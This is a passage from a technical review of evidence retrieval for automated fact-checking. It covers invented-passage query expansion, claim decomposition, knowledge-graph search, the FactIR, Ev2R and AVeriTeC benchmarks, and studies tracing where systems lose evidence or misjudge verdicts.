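Here *g* is the embedding model, *c* is the claim, and *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d<sub>N</sub>* are the invented passages, with *N* = 8. The team scored the top ten sentences by their word overlap with the annotators' answers. BM25 with the claim alone scored 0.187. Re-ranking by embedding raised this to 0.26, and adding the invented passages raised it to 0.28, so most of the gain came from ordinary re-ranking. Finding the evidence for 500 claims took six hours on two H100 processors, or about 43 seconds per claim. A model with eight billion parameters scored 0.275, almost as high as the large one.

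In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025), the same group later questioned whether the invented passages were really invented. For 68% of AVeriTeC claims, a passage by GPT-4o mini contained a sentence that followed from the annotators' evidence, which suggests that the model had seen the information in training. The average F1 score for verdicts was 33.9 out of 100 without invented passages and 35.7 with them. It was 37.0 for the claims with such a sentence and 30.3 for the others.

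This suggests that the method helps less with the claims that most need a search, such as a rumour from this morning. It doesn't prove that the method harms them, because the 33.9 is an average over all claims, and those that the model knows nothing about may be harder for any search.

The group kept the method in its 2025 contest system, described in *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025). That system uses an eight-billion-parameter model to write the passages and takes about 29 seconds per claim in total, partly because the team had embedded and summarised the web pages beforehand, which a live system can't do. The team also found that retrieving ten whole documents covered more of the annotators' evidence (a score of 0.522) than retrieving ten sentences (0.374). Whole documents keep their context but also contain far more text.

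### Splitting the claim into questions

In the earlier example of the diesel ban and the doubled fares, the fare table ranked last, but a separate question about fares would put it first. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) splits each numerical claim into three smaller ones, collects 50 passages for each with BM25 and re-ranks them with a cross-encoder. This triples the number of pairs the cross-encoder has to score. *Fact in Fragments* (2025) similarly finds and ranks evidence for each atomic fact in a claim.

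The main support for splitting comes from the 2024 AVeriTeC contest, which Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. Many of the top teams reported that searching with generated questions instead of the claim was essential for finding good evidence. But there are several reasons for caution:

- The organisers had collected the contest's web pages partly by searching for the annotators' own questions and answers, which favours systems that ask similar questions.
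- The evidence score rewards quantity. When the organisers submitted two extra copies of each of the baseline's questions, its score rose by two points.
- The score had almost no correlation with human ratings of the evidence. For coverage of the annotators' evidence, the correlation was 0.005 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The 2024 system by Yoon and colleagues measured its retrieval gains with the same kind of word matching.
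- That system came second and tied for the best evidence score, although it wrote its questions only after it had found its evidence.

The contest used raw web text. One team found that, for 297 of 500 development claims, the extraction tool had failed on at least one page the annotators had used.

Comparisons of whole systems can't isolate the effect of generating questions. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports an accuracy of 53.2% on the AVeriTeC development set for GPT-4o without evidence and 72.4% for InFact, the 2024 winner, which uses GPT-4o and generates questions. The 19-point difference measures the effect of the whole InFact pipeline.

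Pavlíček and colleagues isolated the effect of a "question ledger", which writes up to three questions about a claim, searches for each, and searches once more for any still unanswered. This takes up to five extra model calls per claim. On 293 claims, with both Wikipedia and archived web pages, the ledger showed no clear gain over a single search, possibly because the system still selects its final passages by how well they match the whole claim. The test used only one model, with nine billion parameters.

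### Adding a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Mira, born in, Alder". Following the links from Acme to its founder, her birthplace and its country would settle the earlier claim about where that founder was born, without relying on shared words. *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (Gong, Paris and colleagues, March 2026) introduces WKGFC, a system built on this idea.

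Gong and colleagues' system finds the names in a claim, looks them up in Wikidata and follows their relations for up to four steps. At each step, a language model keeps the four most relevant relations. An agent, GPT-4o, then decides whether the facts in the resulting graph are sufficient. If they aren't, it can extend the graph or search the web. BM25 ranks the web results, a language model filters them, and the system turns the remaining sentences into triples and adds them to the graph. Gong and colleagues tuned the agent's instructions on 150 claims from FEVER and HoVer.

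The evaluation used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true claims and on false claims. FIRE is an earlier system that alternates between searching the web and attempting a verdict.

| System | FEVER | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 72.3% | 63.4% |
| Web search only | 79.6% | 72.4% |
| Graph and web, fixed steps | 85.4% | 69.4% |
| Graph and web, agent decides | 89.1% | 71.0% |
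| Full system with tuned instructions | 91.9% | 73.2% |
| FIRE | 90.6% | 72.8% |

The graph helps a lot with claims based on Wikipedia. On 465 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, the full system beat web search alone by only 0.8 points, and adding the graph with fixed steps made the result worse. Coverage probably explains the difference. The graph lacked the necessary facts in 30% of the system's errors on FEVER and 75% on AVeriTeC. For example, Wikidata is unlikely to contain a bus regulation from a town like Norvale.

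The graph search can take 16 database queries and 21 model calls per claim before any web search. The tests also leave out claims without verifiable evidence and count partly true claims as false, so they don't show whether the system can recognise when it has too little evidence.

Gong and colleagues report a much larger lead on LIAR-New, a set of 200 PolitiFact claims, with 81.3% against FIRE's 72.8%. But in their comparison of the system's components, the same full system scores only 70.8% on that dataset, which would put it behind FIRE. They don't explain the difference.

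## Larger tests, from ranking to verdict

In the re-ranker test on DRUID, each model ranked about four passages per claim, nearly all on topic. An automated fact-checker in practical use has to find its passages among thousands of pages and then reach a verdict. *FactIR* (V and Setty, 2025) tested search and ranking on a collection of that size, and two studies from 2026 measured how the evidence affects the verdict.

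### Ranking 90,000 documents

FactIR comes from the logs of Factiverse, a company that runs an online fact-checking editor. A user enters a claim, the editor collects evidence through search engines such as Google and Bing, and the user marks whether each piece is relevant. V and Setty kept only feedback given between 2021 and 2023 by professional fact-checkers and people with a journalism background. The benchmark has 100 claims, 90,047 documents and 1,413 relevance judgements, or about 14 per claim. Many of the claims involve statistics or dates.

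A document counts as relevant if its text can help verify the claim. For the claim "Keto diet can cure cancer", an article on the general benefits of the diet is irrelevant, but a study of the diet as a cancer treatment is relevant even if it disproves the claim. This standard is looser than DRUID's, because a relevant document doesn't have to settle the claim alone. Two researchers later reviewed the judgements and considered 88% of them correct.

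V and Setty used every model without further training. The search methods ranked the whole collection, and the re-rankers reordered BM25's top 100 documents.

| Method | Task | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic, small embedding model | search | 0.420 |
| Contriever, embedding model | search | 0.346 |
| BM25 | search | 0.345 |
| ColBERTv2, late interaction | search | 0.325 |
| DPR, embedding model | search | 0.292 |
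| Stella, embedding model | search | 0.098 |
| GTE multilingual | re-rank | 0.368 |
| MiniLM, trained on MS MARCO | re-rank | 0.349 |
| Jina v2 | re-rank | 0.336 |
| BGE v2 | re-rank | 0.312 |
| BGE base | re-rank | 0.301 |

Five of the seven re-rankers that V and Setty tried made BM25's order worse. BM25's top 100 contained 78% of the relevant documents on average, but the re-rankers still put too few of them near the top. The best re-ranker gained only two points, which may be due to chance with 100 claims. The paper gives no margins of error.

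V and Setty blame the failures on training data. DPR, for example, learned from short factual questions, which are unlike a politician's multi-part claim. They credit Snowflake's lead to training that contrasted the right documents with wrong ones on similar topics, so the model had to learn finer differences. Handling distractors would require that skill, but they didn't test the explanation. Stella scored so far below the others that a setup error seems as likely as a real weakness.

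Nobody re-ranked Snowflake's results, which would have been the natural next step.

### When nobody has judged a good document

Users could judge only the documents that Factiverse's own search had found and displayed. Standard scoring software treats every other document as irrelevant, so a system loses points for finding good evidence that nobody has judged.

Suppose three documents in a collection would help check the Norvale claim: the council minutes, a press release and a local news report. Annotators have judged only the minutes. System A ranks the minutes first and finds neither of the others. System B ranks the press release first, the news report second and the minutes third.

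| | Only the minutes judged | All three judged |
|---|---|---|
| System A, nDCG@10 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| System B, nDCG@10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With complete judgements, the order of the two systems reverses. FactIR's missing judgements probably favour methods that resemble Factiverse's search. They could have made Snowflake's lead look larger or smaller than it is, and only further annotation would show which.

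The problem is worse on the open web, where the possible evidence for a claim is practically unlimited. Two fact-checkers may also prove the same thing in different ways. *Ev2R* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of comparing alcohol consumption in South Africa with that of other countries. One fact-checker might find the country's rank in Africa and another its consumption per person in litres, and both approaches would be reasonable.

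Their measure, also called Ev2R, therefore compares facts instead of documents. A language model splits the retrieved evidence and the gold evidence into short factual statements. Precision *P* is the share of retrieved facts that the gold evidence supports, and recall *R* is the share of gold facts that the retrieved evidence supports. A separate, smaller model reads the claim with the retrieved evidence and estimates the probability of the correct verdict, *v*. The final score is

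$$s=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2PR}{P+R}+\frac{1}{2}\,v$$

If one of three retrieved facts matches one of the two facts in the gold evidence, *P* is 1/3, *R* is 1/2 and the first fraction is 0.4. With *v* = 0.9, the evidence scores 0.65. It would have scored zero under a measure that required the annotators' exact document.

The verdict half helps when good evidence differs from the annotators' evidence. For example, one claim is that Nigeria is the fifth largest recipient of money sent home by emigrants. The annotators' evidence puts the country seventh and the retrieved evidence puts it sixth. The two rankings differ, but both refute the claim.

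Akhtar and colleagues compared Ev2R's scores with 278 human ratings of evidence that fact-checking systems had retrieved. The best version's scores had a correlation of 0.50 with ratings of whether the evidence led to the same verdict as the gold evidence, compared with 0.15 for METEOR, an older measure based on matching words. Ev2R's recall score fell by 59.5% when they deleted much of the evidence, but by only 2.9% on average after harmless edits such as substituting synonyms or repeating sentences.

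A correlation of 0.50 is good enough to compare systems over many claims but too weak to trust for a single claim. The verdict half has another weakness, because a leaked fact-check that simply calls the claim false should score well on it. Ev2R also ignores the order of the evidence, so it can't replace nDCG for testing a re-ranker.

### AVeriTeC: real claims with question-and-answer evidence

Those human ratings cover entries to the 2024 contest on AVeriTeC, the dataset that researchers now use most to test whole fact-checking systems on web evidence. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, and the contest organisers added 1,215 newer ones.

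Annotators recorded the evidence as questions and answers. One claim, by the US politician Morgan Griffith, is that the US had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. According to the answers, emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking", a label that most datasets lack.

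The annotation includes a check on whether the evidence is sufficient. One annotator rewrites the claim so that it makes sense on its own, and another writes the questions, answers and verdict. A third annotator then gives a verdict after seeing only the questions and answers. If the two verdicts differ, a new pair of annotators repeats the process, and the team discards the claim if the new pair also disagrees.

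Each claim also comes with its own archive of web pages, 955 on average. To make the search harder, Schlichtkrull and colleagues added pages found by searching for versions of the claim with different names, dates or events. They later found that some archives contained published fact-checks of the claims being tested, and released a cleaned version.

In the 2024 contest, a verdict counted only if its evidence passed a threshold on a METEOR-based score. The 2025 contest used the recall part of Ev2R instead. According to Yoon and colleagues, it also required systems to check each claim in under a minute.

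About 60% of AVeriTeC claims are false, so always answering "refuted" gives a baseline accuracy of about 60%.

### Four datasets compared

In August 2026, Usmanova and colleagues ran simple methods, including TF-IDF word matching, and two leading contest systems on AVeriTeC and three other datasets. The contest systems were AIC CTU, which won the 2025 AVeriTeC contest, and SANCTUARY, which came second. SciFact contains expert-written claims about biomedical research, and ClimateCheck contains social-media claims about the climate. Both use scientific abstracts as evidence, while Climate-FEVER uses Wikipedia.

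| Dataset | Recall at 5: TF-IDF | SANCTUARY | AIC CTU | Recall at 20: TF-IDF | SANCTUARY | AIC CTU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 0.126 | 0.077 | 0.075 | 0.126 | 0.169 | 0.079 |
| SciFact | 0.217 | 0.650 | 0.731 | 0.805 | 0.680 | 0.745 |
| ClimateCheck | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.102 | 0.207 | 0.260 | 0.123 |
| Climate-FEVER | 0.138 | 0.193 | 0.243 | 0.343 | 0.303 | 0.345 |

On AVeriTeC, word matching led at five results but not at twenty. On SciFact, the contest systems were far ahead at five, but word matching found more of the evidence at twenty. A model that reads only five abstracts would do much better with AIC CTU's list. The twenty abstracts that TF-IDF found might be a better starting point for a system with a good re-ranker, though Usmanova and colleagues didn't try that combination.

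The AVeriTeC figures have two problems. First, TF-IDF's recall is the same at five, ten and twenty results. Usmanova and colleagues explain that most claims have only one gold document, so a longer list adds nothing once a system has found it. But TF-IDF missed most of the evidence in its first five results, and the next fifteen should have included at least some of it. A list that stopped at five would produce the same numbers. Second, a result counted as correct if it passed a METEOR threshold, and the contest score built on METEOR had almost no correlation with human ratings of evidence.

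The next table shows verdict accuracy. The first two methods see only the claim.

| Method | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier, claim only | 55.2% | 42.7% | 60.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, claim only | 64.0% | 47.0% | 53.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with BM25 results | 70.8% | 47.3% | 34.5% | 44.2% |
| SANCTUARY | 70.9% | 70.2% | 37.0% | 44.6% |
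| AIC CTU | 60.6% | 56.6% | 39.7% | 45.2% |

On ClimateCheck, a classifier that only counts the words in the claim beat every system that searched for evidence. The classifier can't know anything about the climate, so the labels must be partly predictable from the claims' wording. Search results also lowered the accuracy of Llama 70B by 19 points and that of Llama 8B by 24, compared with the same models judging the claim alone. Informal posts share few words with scientific abstracts, so most of the search results were probably irrelevant.

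Gold evidence improved the two Llama models by 14 to 22 points. The gain was smallest on AVeriTeC and ClimateCheck and largest on Climate-FEVER. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck.

A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, shows the same pattern in a small test.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
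| One TF-IDF search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Up to two rounds of search | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Gold | 87.3% | 70.9% |

With search results, Opus 4.8 got 24 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims right, compared with 51 (81%) from memory and 55 with gold evidence. Usmanova and colleagues attribute the whole gap between search results and gold evidence to the quality of the evidence. But the model was told to judge each claim by the evidence, so if the retrieved pages didn't settle a claim, "not enough evidence" was the sensible answer, and it was marked wrong. The paper doesn't report how many errors were like this. The score from memory is probably inflated, because the model may have seen the published verdicts in training.

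Two language models reviewed a sample of 40 errors and attributed 38% of them to wrong or debatable labels, and Usmanova and colleagues advise against interpreting differences of less than five points between systems. They used only one prompt per dataset, and their main language models, the two Llamas, date from 2024.

### Following the evidence for 293 claims

An accuracy score doesn't show whether a system failed to find the evidence or found it and misjudged it. In November 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues recorded what happened to the gold evidence at each step for 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (a version with deliberately tricky claims) and 100 from AVeriTeC. Qwen 3.5, a nine-billion-parameter model, gave all the verdicts.

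They ran every claim once with the small stores of selected evidence and once with the full collections (all of Wikipedia, or the claim's web archive). The small stores held about 50 passages for each Wikipedia dataset and one to ten question-and-answer pairs for each AVeriTeC claim.

With the small stores, one search found nearly all the evidence. The system still misjudged 62 of the 228 claims that had evidence, and for 56 of those 62 the model had all the evidence in its prompt.

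Some of these errors came from how the model interpreted the evidence. Given a passage that calls *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* science fiction, it didn't conclude that the film is not horror. When the evidence traced a claim to a satirical website, the model's response was that the passages didn't discuss the event itself. It also failed to divide two numbers to check a percentage.

Others came from safeguards the developers had added. After the model answers, a program checks the verdict against a set of rules and replaces any verdict that fails with "not enough information". One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that refutes this and reasoned correctly, but then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The program detected the contradiction and changed the verdict to "not enough information", although the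 model's notes on the passage contained the right answer.

The rule that hurt results most applied to claims about who said what. It withheld ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. Words on a list of reporting verbs triggered it, so it also applied to the claim "35% of revenue goes to states", where "states" is a noun. On AVeriTeC, the rules together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

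A different model would not necessarily fix this. Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical evidence to ten models from eight families, and every one answered "not enough information" for some claims that have a definite verdict. The count ranged from 17 to 82 out of 215 and was lowest for the small Qwen model.

### Where the evidence disappears in a full collection

Searching the full collections lowered accuracy on all three datasets.

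| Dataset | Small stores, one search | Full collection, one search | Full collection, search agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% | 57.0% | 51.6% |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0% | 36.0% | 42.0% |

The search agent chose its own queries and used eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one. Its gains and losses were all within the margin of error. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it scored 1.5 points lower than a single search. It also ended with complete evidence for fewer claims, partly because it dropped evidence it had already found. A method that needs less compute, which asks the model whether the evidence is enough and searches again if it isn't, gained one to four points in the most carefully controlled run.

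For each wrong verdict on a claim with gold evidence, Pavlíček and colleagues found the first point where some of that evidence was missing.

| First gap in the evidence | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but not among the 40 search results | 0 | 28 |
| Among the 40 results, but not in the final selection of up to eight passages | 2 | 3 |
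| No gap, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The re-ranker narrows the 40 search results to the final eight passages, and only three errors began at that step. In this system, a better re-ranker could not have prevented the 65 errors where evidence was missing before re-ranking. But the AVeriTeC figures count whole pages, so the table does not show cases where the re-ranker chose the wrong paragraph from a cited page. Such cases must be few, because only six AVeriTeC claims had every cited page in the final selection.

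All 37 errors in the first row involve AVeriTeC claims. Of the 99 claims whose annotations cite a web page, only 39 had every cited page in their archive. This is odd, because the contest organisers say they added the annotators' documents to the archives. Failed downloads or differently written web addresses could explain the missing pages, but Pavlíček and colleagues don't discuss the cause.

Missing pages can't fully explain the lower accuracy on AVeriTeC. Where the archive had every cited page, the number of correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13 out of 39. Where at least one page was missing, it fell from 38 to 23 out of 60. More than a third of the verdicts in the second group were still correct, so the system either found other evidence or relied on information from the model's training.

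On Wikipedia, the loss has a different cause. Nearly all the new errors are on claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information", while the system did about as well as before on claims that the evidence supports or refutes. Of the 65 "not enough information" claims, the system got 49 right with the small stores and only 14 with all of Wikipedia. For 39 of the 65, the small store had contained nothing on the subject, which made it easy to abstain. The full Wikipedia has pages on the subject, and the model usually took them as proof that the claim was true or false.

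That looks like the common mistake of treating on-topic passages as sufficient evidence. But Wikipedia may also contain evidence that the annotators missed, which would make some of the "wrong" verdicts right, and Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check for this.

They also list other limits. They had used all 293 claims while developing the system, and only one small model ran the searches. Running the same search twice on the full collections changed 32 of the 293 verdicts and shifted accuracy by two to five points, although the model had received identical input for all but one claim. The archives also contain no text written to mislead a search engine, so results on the live web could be worse.

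### Why the two studies are compatible

Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval limits accuracy, while Pavlíček and colleagues found that most errors occurred after retrieval when evidence was easy to find. Both results can be true because the teams ran much the same comparison in opposite directions. Accuracy rose when one team replaced search results with gold evidence, and fell when the other replaced selected evidence with a full collection.

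Some errors in judgement remain even when the evidence is good. Claude Opus 4.8 got eight of 63 AVeriTeC claims wrong with gold evidence. Fewer of these errors appear when the system searches a full collection, because it often fails to find the evidence the model needs. A developer who improves the search should therefore expect a smaller gain in correct verdicts, since the model will misjudge some claims even with complete evidence.

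Searching again also recovered little across the studies. A second round of search raised Opus 4.8's score on AVeriTeC from 24 correct verdicts to 30, far below the 55 it reached with gold evidence.

Both studies probably overstate what a better search of web pages could achieve. Their "gold" evidence on AVeriTeC consists of answers that annotators wrote while working out the verdict. A perfect search would return the pages behind those answers, with their menus, irrelevant paragraphs and missing context.

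### What makes a model use a passage

If a model can have the right passage and still give the wrong verdict, it would help to know which passages it uses. To study this with DRUID, Hagström and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B whether each claim was true, first without evidence and then with one passage, and recorded the probabilities of the answers "True", "False" and "None".

For each answer *t*, they calculated the change as a share of the largest change possible:

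$$\Delta(t)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p_1(t)-p_0(t)}{1-p_0(t)} & \text{if the probability rose or stayed the same}\\[2ex]\dfrac{p_1(t)-p_0(t)}{p_0(t)} & \text{if it fell}\end{cases}$$

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability without the passage and *p*<sub>1</sub> the probability with it. The passage's score is the average of the three changes, with the sign reversed for the answers that the passage should make less likely. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

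Suppose a passage supports the claim. When the model is given the passage, its probability for "True" rises from 0.4 to 0.7, while "False" falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and "None" falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Each probability has moved half as far as it could in the right direction, so the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the passage moved the model away from the verdict the passage supports.

Negative scores were common on the two artificial datasets, especially for passages that refute the claim, and rare on DRUID. Artificial tests therefore exaggerate how often models resist evidence. They also exaggerate how often evidence contradicts a model's answer from memory. Llama's answer contradicted 97% of the supporting passages in CounterFact and 58% of those in DRUID.

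Hagström and colleagues then checked whether measurable traits of a passage, such as its length, reading ease, perplexity, hedging and overlap with the claim, predict its score. On DRUID, each trait correlated only weakly with the score, although Llama made somewhat less use of long passages that refute a claim. Both models preferred refutations from fact-checking sites, which suggests that the source matters more. Hagström and colleagues suspect that fact-checks combine several useful traits that no single measure captures.

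A re-ranker would therefore be unlikely to improve the verdict much just by favouring passages that are short, readable or similar to the claim. The evidence is limited to correlations in two fairly small models, Llama and Pythia. Llama followed the passages more faithfully on every dataset, so a passage that changes one model's verdict may not change another's.
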